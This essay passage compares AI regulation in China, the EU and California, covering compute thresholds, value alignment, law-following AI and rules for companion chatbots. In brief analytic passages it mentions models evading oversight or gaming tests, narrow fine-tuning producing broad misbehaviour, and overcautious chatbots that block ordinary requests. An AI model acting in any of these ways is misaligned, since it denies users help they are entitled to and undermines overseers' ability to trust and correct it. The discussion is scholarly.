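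The EU AI Act combines these approaches, though most of its duties depend on how AI is used. In *《欧盟人工智能法案》的背景、主要内容与评价* ("The EU AI Act: background, main content and assessment", 2024), the German labour lawyer Wolfgang Däubler explained to Chinese readers what the Act means for employers. The Act may ban software that analyses employees' emotions, while an employer who uses AI on job applicants has duties that depend on whether the system counts as high-risk. The Act's rules for large models and California's frontier statute start from the model itself, while China's main rule on generative AI starts from the service.

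### What the 2023 measures cover

Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public. The exemption depends only on who receives the output, whatever the model's abilities, so a laboratory can train a model of any size, and a bank can use one to draft internal memos, without the measures applying to either.

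Article 22 defines a provider broadly enough to include a company that offers its model through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The measures therefore still cover a developer whose customers build the chatbot. A developer that sells access to a handful of companies for their internal work probably falls outside the measures, since no member of the public receives the content, but the measures don't define "the public".

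Under Article 9, the provider is responsible as a "producer" of online content. The term comes from older internet rules, which distinguish those who make content from the platforms that host it. Producers must not make illegal content, such as material that endangers national security, and must guard against merely "bad" content, such as vulgarity or regional discrimination. Platforms must manage accounts, review posts and deal with rumours. The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) concluded that a service like ChatGPT is both a producer and a platform, so its operator needs both sets of controls.

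Chatbot companies carry a heavy burden because they have to answer for sentences that nobody wrote and that only the user may ever read. A newspaper can read an article before printing it, and a forum can point to the user who wrote a post.

The provider's duties also cover the model itself. Article 7 requires lawful training data and lawfully obtained base models. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report the matter. Article 17 also requires services able to influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. China therefore does regulate models once someone offers them to the public.

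The Cyberspace Administration's April 2023 draft was broader than the final measures and covered the whole path from development to service, as Fujio Kawashima of Kobe University recounts in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules", 2025). The final text of July put much more emphasis on innovation and added an express exemption for research. China Daily wrote in April 2026 that the measures concentrate on the service layer while leaving room for technology to develop at the model level.

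Angela Huyue Zhang, a specialist in Chinese regulation, sees the leniency as deliberate. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that the measures give the public little protection and serve largely to signal to industry that the state wants AI to grow. She doubts the government's commitment to strict rules because it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. Yet she also describes the security assessment as a licensing requirement that no other country had imposed on such services. These claims are compatible because the measures strictly control what people in China may read but are lenient about nearly everything a developer does before its service reaches them.

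Regulating services is also practical because regulators can reach them easily. According to Zhang, by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT out of their apps. That summer Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Officials did not need to know how any of those models worked, which is a considerable advantage for a regulator worried about public opinion.

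### Whether the model should be a legal category of its own

Zhang Linghan published the best-known objection to the existing categories in the same month as the final measures. In *生成式人工智能的法律定位与分层治理* ("The legal positioning and layered governance of generative AI", 2023), she starts from how the industry works, with one company training a foundation model, another adapting it into a specialised model, and a third building an application. Chinese internet rules recognise technical supporters, service providers and content producers, but in her view none of these roles properly fits the companies in that chain.

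In a medical app, for example, the company that trained the underlying model does more than give technical support, because its training affects every answer. But that company doesn't run the app, and it seems odd to call it the producer of a particular answer when another company has retrained the model on medical records and the patient wrote the question.

Zhang's solution is to make the model a new object of regulation and to use different rules for each layer:

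- Foundation models would count as digital infrastructure, because every industry can build on them and because they produce both content for people and training data for other machines. The law at this layer would put development first.
- Specialised models would get inclusive and prudent regulation, with classification by type and risk and "safe harbours", conditions under which a company avoids liability.
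- Applications would face agile regulation that adapts quickly and tolerates reasonable mistakes.

The comparison with infrastructure is the weakest step in the argument. Governments have good reasons to help build roads and power grids, which serve every industry, but they also set unusually strict safety rules for them because so much depends on them. An error in a foundation model can spread to every application built on it, so the comparison supports strict duties at least as well as it supports a development-first approach. The 2024 draft law by Zhang's group partly addresses this by adding duties for the largest foundation models.

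Su Yu, who teaches law at the police ministry's university in Beijing, is more cautious about fixed categories. His *大型语言模型的法律风险与治理路径* ("Legal risks of large language models and paths for governing them", 2024) starts from the premise that language models usually underlie general-purpose services and bring several kinds of risk at once. They can produce harmful content, leak data, infringe people's rights and help users cheat. He therefore proposes careful experiments that combine inclusive and prudent regulation with three other methods. "Layered" governance separates the levels of the technology, "deep" governance is best understood as examining the data and algorithms behind the output, and "agile" governance adjusts the rules as problems appear.

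Su's flexible approach suits a technology that changes quickly. But his methods mostly describe how a regulator should work, while a company mainly needs to know what it must do. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for somebody, the cause could be the training data, the model or the app's failure to check facts. Deep governance would help to find the cause, but it would not settle which company should have prevented the error. An agile regulator might give a different answer to that question each year.

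Zhang Xin of the University of International Business and Economics argues that regulation should follow AI's industrial value chain, from the companies that make the technology to those that apply it. Her reason, given to Yang and Liu (2024) in *AI revolution*, is that older AI rules assumed narrow systems built for one task, whereas generative AI can be used in different settings and its risks change with the setting.

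Dividing duties along the chain works best when each link is a separate company and the companies share information, but often these conditions aren't met. Alibaba trains models, rents out the computers that run them and offers its own chatbot, so dividing duties among the links may just mean that one company files three sets of paperwork. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download doesn't know who the next link is. Chain-based rules would need a default for both cases, probably that duties stay with the developer unless another company takes over enough control.

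Ding Xiaodong of Renmin University, who published a Chinese translation of the whole EU AI Act (2024), doesn't want China to copy it. In *人工智能风险的法律规制* ("The legal regulation of AI risk", 2024), he argues that the Act's risk grades are unscientific and rigid because it tries to handle unsafe products and violations of fundamental rights in one system. He also thinks its rules for large models are unreasonable. Those rules were among the most disputed parts of the Act in Europe too, according to *人工智能监管的路径选择* ("Choosing a path for AI regulation", 2024), which recommends that China combine general rules with rules for specific sectors.

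Ding would regulate AI according to where it is used, so hospital AI would come under medical law and AI in cars under vehicle law. The duties would fall on whoever uses the AI or sells a product containing it. Model developers would largely regulate themselves, except where national security or major public safety is at stake. Victims of commercial AI could sue for compensation. Public authorities would face separate rules.

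Most of this is persuasive for hiring, lending and medicine, where experienced regulators already exist. The exception for major public safety is the weak point, because someone must decide which models are dangerous enough to qualify before any harm occurs, which is the problem Ding wants to avoid. A lawsuit is a poor remedy for an attack on a power grid, and regulating users does little to stop criminals.

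Ding and Zhang Linghan start from different positions, but both accept some rules on models themselves and want most duties to vary with the application. They disagree about the default. Zhang would have the law cover models explicitly but keep the burden at that level light, while Ding would regulate models only for specific, severe reasons. Ding's default seems better for ordinary harms, but under Zhang's, a regulator would already know who the developers were when a severe risk appeared.

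Engineers have since made a similar division. Jia Kun and colleagues, in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* ("Risk analysis and response strategies for large language models", 2026), separate dangers inside the model from dangers in its application and grade them as high, medium or low. In their method, AI and human experts analyse real incidents together. This is useful for known problems, but a new model has no incidents to analyse. That is one reason Western legislators looked for a measure available before release.

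### Counting training operations

European and Californian legislators chose training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes roughly six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations.

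Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission may also apply the same classification to a model below this threshold if it has equivalent capabilities, and may change the threshold without a new statute.

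California sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, the figure in Biden's revoked executive order. The threshold is part of California's definition of a frontier model, so a developer below it has no presumption to rebut, and the state can't designate its model individually. A state agency must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. The heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

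In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make a careful case for using training compute as a regulatory threshold. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it to some extent from the chips and the time used. Large training runs are also so expensive that a high threshold spares small companies. But Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

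Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, replied in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let a newer model match an older one with far fewer operations. A model can also improve after training if it gets more time for each question. Developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, which may transfer much of the ability at a fraction of the cost. A specialised biology model might be dangerous even if it is much smaller than leading chatbot models.

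DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, is a good example for Hooker's side. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold, yet in the company's own tests the model performed close to the leading American models of the time. The EU could still designate such a model, but California's definition would exclude it however capable it was.

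Chinese rules and most Chinese writing use other measures. The most important in practice is Article 17's test of whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from a 2018 rule that covers forums, chat groups, livestreaming and similar services, and any other service that gives the public a channel to express opinions or could mobilise people to act. The rule sets no minimum number of users, which leaves the regulator wide discretion.

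Others classify AI by type or sector. Chen Bing and Dong Siyan, in *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设* ("A framework for governing competition in general-purpose large models", 2025), divide models into general, industry and vertical types by their technical features and the field they serve. Inclusion on the CASS negative list would depend partly on how important an AI product is to the economy and society. The essay *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation", 2026) objects to treating AI as uniform and argues that rules should match what a system can do, how intelligently it does it, and the task it is given. That is sensible, but a system's intelligence is much harder to measure than its computing power.

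Compute plays a small role in the Chinese debate. The draft by Zhang Linghan's group mentions it without giving a number, and China's planned export controls include a threshold in parameters. This small role makes sense because Chinese regulators mainly worry about influence on opinion, which depends far more on a chatbot's audience than on what it cost to train. American chip restrictions probably matter too, because Chinese companies have had to economise on compute. A threshold like California's might therefore catch American models and miss most of their Chinese competitors.

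The opinion test also has a gap, because it applies much more obviously to a poetry chatbot with ten million users than to a coding tool that can break into computer networks.

### One model in China, the EU and California

The 250-billion-parameter model from the calculation above used three times the EU's compute threshold and 30 per cent of California's. Its developer might first keep it in the laboratory and then sell the public access through an interface. A customer might later use it to screen job applicants.

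| Step | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and use in the laboratory | The Interim Measures don't apply; general data laws do, and some sensitive research needs an ethics review | The developer must notify the Commission if it intends to market the model in the EU; most other duties wait for release | The frontier statute doesn't apply |
| Sale to the public through an interface | The developer becomes a provider, with duties on content, training data and labelling; if the service can influence opinion, it also needs an assessment and filing | The developer must document the model, respect copyright and summarise its training data; it must also test for systemic risk, reduce it, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | The frontier statute still doesn't apply; a separate 2024 law requires a public summary of the training data |
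| A customer's use in hiring | The Personal Information Protection Law requires an impact assessment and fair, transparent decisions | High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 | State employment rules apply discrimination law to automated hiring tools |

The EU's duty to notify can apply while a model is still in the laboratory. A developer must notify within two weeks of knowing that its model's training will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, and it may know this before training ends because it has to book the computers in advance. The Act otherwise excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. A company with no plans to sell in the EU does not have to notify.

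Opening the interface changes the developer's position most in China and the EU. In China, the developer is now responsible for what the model writes. Its duties there don't depend on compute, so they would be the same if it had used a hundredth as much, or 3 × 10^23 operations. In the EU, using that amount would remove the presumption of systemic risk and the four heavier duties that come with it. The lighter duties would probably stay, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model able to generate language is general-purpose.

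California counts later training as well as the original run, so its frontier statute would apply to this model only if the developer used more than 7 × 10^25 further operations to train it. All three legal systems have rules on the hiring decision itself, regardless of compute, which supports Ding's view that familiar harms don't need a special theory of models.

Now suppose the model turns out to be very good at hacking, and the developer never sells it. The company's engineers use it every day to write software and to help train its successor. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could do damage through its connection to the company's systems.

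The Interim Measures don't apply, because the public receives no service. Chinese criminal and cybersecurity law still covers an actual attack, and the ethics rules may require a review of some research, but neither imposes a general duty to look for dangerous abilities. The same gap exists if a company in China serves only customers abroad, since Article 2 covers only services to the public in mainland China.

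The EU's position is only somewhat better. The Act's preamble says the duties on model providers shouldn't apply to a developer's own model if it is used purely for internal processes, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. Using the model to write accounting software probably meets these conditions. Using it to train a commercial successor is harder to classify, because that use is arguably essential to the later product. A specialised biology model can also fall outside the rules on large models if it isn't general enough.

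California's law would not cover this model, but if training had used more than 10^26 operations, California would have the clearest rule of the three. A large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of that risk, by default every three months, and the state relies on those assessments. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue has none of these internal-use duties, even if its model exceeds the training threshold.

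China could close its gap without copying either threshold by requiring developers to report any internal model that scores above a set level in tests of hacking or biological knowledge. This would fit Ding's exception for major public safety. But testing every experimental version would be expensive, so developers would first need a way to choose which models to test. Compute could help with that choice, especially if regulators also required developers to report smaller models that are unexpectedly capable.

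## Setting the values a model must follow

Chinese law requires providers of public chatbots to ensure that the chatbots' answers uphold a specific list of values. The EU AI Act contains no such list, and American companies mostly write their own. Whoever writes the list, engineers have to turn words such as "fairness" or "harmony" into training data, and doing so involves many of the decisions about values.

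### How values get into a model

A large model first learns to continue text, and its training text includes insults, scams and propaganda as well as good advice. Developers then shape its behaviour, usually by combining human feedback, written principles and filters.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, r. The usual formula is:

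probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The developer then trains the large model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The model's values therefore depend heavily on who compared the answers and what instructions they had.

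Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, also uses written principles, in a method it calls constitutional AI. An AI judge compares answers against the principles, and the developer trains the model on those judgments. This needs fewer human labellers, and outsiders can read the principles if the company publishes them. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" doesn't define harm, so the judgment depends on what the AI judge learned about harm in its own training.

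Filters outside the model check the user's question before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and block whatever matches a forbidden pattern. A provider can add a name to a filter in an afternoon, much faster than it can retrain the model. Chinese services use both filters and training. When a *Wired* reporter tested DeepSeek's model in January 2025, the company's app deleted some politically sensitive answers after the model had begun writing them. A copy of the model running without the app still showed a political slant from its training.

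### What Article 4 asks of an engineer

Article 4 of the 2023 Interim Measures requires providers and users of generative AI services to uphold the core socialist values. The official list has four values for the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law) and four for the individual (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness). An engineer can't determine from the list alone whether a chatbot should help a tenant write an angry letter to a landlord.

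The rest of the clause is more specific. It bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans false and harmful information and the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. Other parts of Article 4 cover discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and the accuracy of answers.

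A filter can catch much of the banned content, but some duties apply earlier. Providers must take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data and train the model. Under Article 8, they must also write clear, workable rules for data labellers, train them and check samples of their work. Someone who compares two chatbot answers is labelling data, so Chinese law already applies to one of the main ways a model acquires its values.

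A provider risks punishment if its model gives a banned answer, but gains very little from a thoughtful answer to a sensitive question. The easiest response is therefore to refuse or change the subject, although the question-bank test that precedes filing limits how many ordinary questions a model may refuse.

Chinese institutions sometimes use "value alignment" in a political sense. The University of Cologne's *AI for China's Courts* (2026) quotes marketing for Faxin, a legal model that draws on the content controls of the People's Court Press. The marketing promises "a correct political orientation, public opinion guidance, and value alignment." One advertisement can't show how Chinese engineers use the term, but foreign readers shouldn't assume it refers only to ethics.

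The Party chose the twelve values and the ministries wrote the bans, but companies turn both into labelling rules. This gives some support to the argument by Chen and Xu, two researchers at British universities, that the state, companies and society produce China's content norms together. Ordinary users play a smaller part. They can complain to the provider or report a service that breaks the rules, but a service that refuses a request unnecessarily usually hasn't broken any.

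### The proposal to govern through alignment

Cao Jianfeng (2026) argues in *From Principle to Practice*, an article in the *German Law Journal*, that value alignment should be a central method of Chinese AI governance. Cao is an associate professor at Shenzhen University's law school. He was also a research fellow at Tencent Research Institute from 2015 to 2026, according to Berggruen Institute's *Jianfeng Cao*, so he has first-hand knowledge of the industry but also worked for a company that his proposals would affect.

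Cao argues that China's rules govern AI from the outside. They specify what a system may do, what data it may use and what content it must avoid, and regulators step in after something goes wrong. The rules contain much less about how to make a system behave well in situations nobody foresaw. He gives the example of a childcare robot that is told to keep a child well fed, finds the refrigerator empty and cooks the family pet, which no regulator is likely to have banned in advance.

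He identifies four gaps in the present system:

- Ethical principles often don't reach practice. A company can promise fairness, but regulators have few systematic audits or technical checks to find out whether its model is fair.
- The rules are fragmented and tend to arrive late. China regulated deepfakes after they had become prominent, and an AI agent that works across many fields may fit none of the existing rules.
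- Companies tend to do what the government demands and no more. Cao cites analyses which found that Chinese AI companies publish less research on safety and alignment than Western ones.
- Filing and safety assessment happen privately between companies and regulators, so users can't tell whether a model respects their interests or merely meets the legal minimum.

Cao's contrast between outside and inside is too sharp, because the 2023 measures already cover data selection, labelling and retraining. He concedes part of this when he calls the existing duty to follow mainstream values "effectively a value alignment mandate at the content level". His first and fourth gaps are more convincing, because a regulator who sees only a model's answers can't easily distinguish a model that has learned to treat people fairly from one that has learned to recognise the test.

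Cao's legal proposals start with the long-planned AI law, which could require advanced systems to be aligned with human values and to pass tests in set scenarios. Companies would add an analysis of alignment to their filings. A standards body could write "Basic Value Alignment Requirements". Shenzhen is already developing a municipal standard for pre-trained models, which Cao describes as China's first on the subject. A new commission could inspect algorithm designs and even source code, and developers of frontier models might have to submit regular alignment reports.

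Another proposal would shift the burden of proof to providers. If an automated decision harmed someone, the provider would have to show that the system had relied only on permitted factors. This could matter more than all the reports, since a bank can rarely explain why a large model rejected a particular loan applicant. Inspecting source code would help much less, because a large model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned parameters.

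On ethics, Cao recommends an explicit principle of alignment, practical guides for developers, and professional training with certificates, as in medicine. Review boards would include lawyers, sociologists and perhaps members of the community. He wants companies to put every model above a certain capability through an alignment procedure, share data on human preferences, publish the principles their models follow and accept outside audits. He also mentions experts who want AI companies to devote 30 per cent of their computing resources to safety research.

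Nobody can yet measure alignment well. Cao acknowledges that evaluation still relies mainly on people checking answers by hand, that countries and organisations use different standards, and that engineers have no agreed method. A law that required proof of alignment now would probably produce a lot of paperwork about training procedures. Requiring companies to publish their models' principles is more realistic, because they can do it immediately and users can compare the principles with the model's behaviour.

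Cao also considers whose values a model should follow. People disagree, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Values also change, so a model that suits the morals of 2025 may need retraining by 2035. Cao says that leaving the choice to researchers is unrealistic, and he praises an American experiment in which about 1,000 members of the public helped write a model's principles. But he does not propose a similar exercise for China, where participants would have to work within the official list, or discuss what should happen if they rejected part of it.

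### Putting humans at the centre, or beside the machine

Cheng and Gong, in *A Logical Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence Governance on the Path of Humanism*, cite a 2024 article in the law journal *China Legal Science* on "personalised" value alignment. Cao describes a similar idea, in which developers would fit a model to a person, culture or profession while keeping a common ethical minimum. For a public chatbot in China, Article 4 would supply most of that minimum.

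Cheng Le and Gong Xuan of Zhejiang University's law school describe large models as a new kind of intelligent entity in "species-level antagonism" with human communities. In response, they propose humanism, the principle that technology must serve human needs and welfare. They apply it to cooperation between regions, making models easier to explain and control, bias, and the law itself. Law has to be stable while social values change, so they call for "democratic dynamism" to make the law more adaptable.

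Humanism, as a duty to put humans first, is more useful for disputes between people and machines than for disputes among people. When a worker and an employer want different advice from the same chatbot, the law has to decide whose interest matters more, and this duty can't settle that because both are human.

Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue, ethicists at Southeast University in Nanjing, see human-centred thinking as part of the problem. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (2026), they warn of "reverse value alignment", in which people gradually adopt the values of their machines. First, people trust a system that only appears to be aligned, perhaps because its maker advertises it as ethical. Then they rely on it for their own judgements and learn to phrase their thoughts in ways it handles well. Finally, they give less weight to anything a computer can't calculate.

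The second stage is easy to recognise in anyone who has reworded a question several times to suit a chatbot. The larger prediction is hard to test because it depends mostly on philosophical argument and, as Sun and Wang accept, the process is still hidden. It still raises a problem for China's value rules, because if hundreds of millions of people learn from chatbots that uphold an official list of values, later surveys showing support for that list will partly measure the chatbots' influence. The same applies to surveys showing support for the principles a company wrote for a popular American model.

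Sun and Wang propose treating people and AI as two subjects that adjust to each other. They would give robots bodies so that they can learn values from experience, and limit an AI system's lifespan, abilities, resources and social influence. They would also give AI a place in the chain of social responsibility, where it would be subject to supervision and even sanctions. Legislators could write a limited lifespan into a licence fairly easily, but punishing a model would be of little use if it drew attention away from the company that profits from the model.

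They also cite a 2025 experiment by the research group Truthful AI, University College London and others, in which fine-tuning apparently aligned models on a narrow coding task made them behave badly in many unrelated areas. A hospital or bank that adapts a model could therefore damage the values its developer trained into it, and a duty on the developer alone would not prevent this.

### Turning twelve values into 257,609 rules

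In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried to make the core socialist values specific enough for engineers to use. The team, based mainly at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, expanded the twelve values into 50 narrower ones with help from experts. It then collected 257,609 "rules of thumb", sentences that name an action and judge it, in the style of "It is rude to interrupt an elderly person."

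The team took 71,411 rules from two English-language collections of everyday moral judgements, Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus, after using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B model to remove those that didn't fit the Chinese framework. They used the same model to extract another 190,678 from Chinese material, including People's Daily and answers on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. More than a quarter of the initial collection of Chinese value rules therefore started out in English, which makes sense because everyday rules, such as not stealing from a friend, don't need a separate national version.

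Forty trained annotators then reviewed 36,000 rules, about one in seven. Two people checked each rule and a third settled disagreements. They removed 1,980 rules as irrelevant and found only 204 that conflicted with the framework. The first two reviewers agreed closely, scoring above 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But they were checking whether rules conflicted with the official framework, so their agreement doesn't show that they shared its values. An AI model reviewed the remaining rules, using the human decisions as examples.

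To test whether Chinese people recognised the values, the team also wrote 170 scenarios on six sensitive themes where the Chinese and English rules gave different guidance. Each scenario had one answer based on C-VARC, one based on the English rule and one distractor. Five people with Chinese cultural backgrounds, who had not helped build the corpus, chose the C-VARC answer between 87.5 and 98.2 per cent of the time. Seven large models answered the same questions.

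| Theme | Average for the five people | Average for the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogacy | 96.4% | 72.0% |
| Prejudice | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Politics | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Firearms | 98.2% | 86.1% |
| Drugs | 100% | 99.6% |
| Suicide | 96.8% | 95.7% |

Random guessing would give 33 per cent, so the five clearly recognised the rules. But so small a group can't show how widely Chinese people share them. If only 55 per cent of a population favoured an answer, five people chosen at random would still all pick it about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Some themes probably also had very few questions, since every person's score on prejudice is a multiple of 20 per cent, which is what five scenarios would produce.

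On political questions, the three Chinese models chose the C-VARC answer 84 per cent of the time on average and the four American ones 37 per cent, while the five people ranged from 68 to 96 per cent. Wu and colleagues interpret politics separately and leave it out of their main claim of cultural consistency. That is a reasonable way to report an outlier, but this result matters most to a Chinese regulator because political content comes first in Article 4.

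In the training experiment, the team used a DeepSeek model to write 5,000 practice questions and answers from value labels alone, and another 5,000 from the labels and concrete rules. On a Chinese test of moral judgement, a small Llama model from the American company Meta scored 62.9 per cent before this training, 53.1 per cent after training with labels alone, and 66.0 per cent after training with labels and rules. A small Qwen model improved both ways, from 81.5 per cent to 83.1 with labels alone and 86.1 with labels and rules. Both models were far smaller than the leading chatbots, so the result may not apply to them, but it suggests that training a model on the twelve words in the law alone could be a poor way to comply with it.

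The team also found 80,901 pairs of concrete rules that conflicted, and turned them into 404,505 moral dilemmas. It gave 17 models a sample of 10,998, and in 65 per cent of these at least two models chose differently. That threshold is low, because a single model differing from the other 16 meets it. Still, the official list doesn't rank harmony against justice, so an annotator or another AI model will often have to choose between them.

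### Law and company constitutions as alternatives

Some Western researchers would take a model's values from existing law. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Noam Kolt and colleagues propose designing AI systems to comply with legal rules, applying lawyers' methods of interpretation to hard cases, and using legal concepts to address problems of trust and cooperation. Law is an attractive source because voters in a democracy have some influence over it and courts already exist to settle what it means.

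In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make the narrower proposal that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when their owners order them to. They mainly fear "AI henchmen", which would carry out crimes that a human employee or official might refuse to commit. They are particularly concerned about agents working for governments.

A law-following chatbot in China would have to uphold the core socialist values, because Chinese law requires it. Legal alignment therefore has no fixed moral content and takes on whatever is good or bad in the local legal system. Kolt and colleagues refer to rules made by legitimate institutions and processes, which would exclude some laws. But somebody has to judge which institutions are legitimate, and a company that sells its model in forty countries would probably prefer not to make that judgment.

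The law also does not cover many things, including most lies between friends. Under guidance that China's Supreme People's Court issued in 2021, a judge in a civil case that no rule covers should look to custom or the most similar provision, guided by the core socialist values. A chatbot could use the same method, with this official list of values guiding it where the law has no rule.

Anthropic fills the gaps itself. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it asks the model to respect the rule of law, but treats conscience as a backstop where the law would permit something morally catastrophic. This at least offers an answer to unjust laws, though the drawback is that Anthropic also trains the conscience. Cao wants AI to reject both unlawful and unethical requests, which leaves open what it should do when the law demands something unethical.

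Anyone can read and criticise that constitution, or the Model Spec that OpenAI first published in 2024. A dissatisfied user can switch to another model, but can't vote on the text or appeal against it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes the experiment that Cao praises, which tried to give the public more say. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles, and the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. A model trained on it showed less bias in nine social categories and performed about as well on language and mathematics. The organisers still chose the participants and decided how to combine the statements.

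Public votes tend to produce one list, but many researchers would prefer a model to represent several views. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective that the user selects, or give answers in the same proportions as a population would. A Chinese provider could use all three for questions about raising children or caring for parents, but not for questions about Taiwan's status, because Article 4 protects national unity.

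In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only large models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. The order is much narrower than Article 4 because it covers only government purchases, and a company can decline to sell. A general American rule on what chatbots may say to the public would face serious objections under the First Amendment. *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, warns that wider adoption of China's framework would damage freedom of expression worldwide. The warning is reasonable for Article 4's political bans but weaker for its rules on discrimination and privacy, which few liberal governments would reject.

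### One request under three standards

Suppose a factory in Guangdong has not paid its 300 workers for three months. One of them asks a chatbot to write a message calling everyone to gather outside the city government offices the next morning.

Several of the official values under the 2023 measures, including justice and the rule of law, favour the worker. But Chinese law requires organisers to apply for a police permit five days before a demonstration, and a group that petitions the government in person may send no more than five representatives. A message calling on 300 people to gather could also count as undermining social stability, so a compliant service would refuse to write it. A good service would offer to draft a complaint to the labour inspectors and explain the rule about representatives. An overcautious one would block the whole conversation because of the words "gather" and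 "government", which would leave the worker without useful help even though both responses satisfy Article 4's bans.

A model built only to follow the law would reach nearly the same result in Guangdong. It would refuse because of the permit and petition rules, and it would have just as much reason to take the wage law seriously. If the factory were in California, the model should write the message, because a peaceful gathering on the pavement usually needs no permit there and federal law protects most private employees who act together over pay.

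A model trained on a constitution like Anthropic's would have to weigh the workers' grievance, the local law and the danger to the person asking. It might write the message and warn that the police could detain the organisers, or it might suggest the five representatives instead. Relying on judgement makes the model less predictable, even to someone who has read the whole constitution, but judgement is the only one of the three standards under which a ban on peaceful protest might not decide the model's answer. A company that offered the model to the public in China would still have to follow Article 4.

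### From harmful content to emotional dependence

When a chatbot tells a lonely user "I missed you today", the message contains little that a content filter would block. Any harm builds up over months of such messages. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued provisional measures on AI services that imitate human interaction. The University of Cologne's *Love, Simulated* calls them the world's first dedicated national regulation of such services and explains that Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right.

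The measures took effect on 15 July. Companies had already begun to react, as the South China Morning Post reported that month in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*.

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. It required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and bring in a human if someone spoke of suicide. It also prohibited services that imitate an elderly user's relatives. Training data had to accord with the core socialist values and reflect traditional Chinese culture, which extended the 2023 duty on values to artificial friends and partners.

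In *Value Embedding and Negative Governance*, Xin (2026) compares the Chinese rules with those of New York and California. She finds that American law treats AI companions as neutral tools and leaves the relationship to the user, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. In her account, China accepts that users are vulnerable and builds ethical values into the product's design.

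The contrast is fair overall but somewhat overstated. New York's law requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, but it also requires reminders, at least every three hours in a long conversation, that the companion isn't human. California requires providers to remind known minors to take breaks and to take steps against showing them sexually explicit material. The reminders and the protections for minors apply even when there is no sign of a crisis. But neither state requires companies to judge whether an adult has become too attached.

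That judgement is difficult. A widow who talks to a chatbot every evening may be withdrawing from her friends, or her friends may have died. To find out which, the provider has to analyse her very private conversations, and a cautious company might cut her off to avoid trouble with the regulator. The American approach is not to intervene, which protects her privacy but also means that nobody has to notice if the chatbot is making her life worse. California lets users sue if a provider's breach of the law injures them, but a lawsuit won't help much if her only injury is that she has lost touch with her daughter.

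## Testing and filing a model before release, and policing it afterwards

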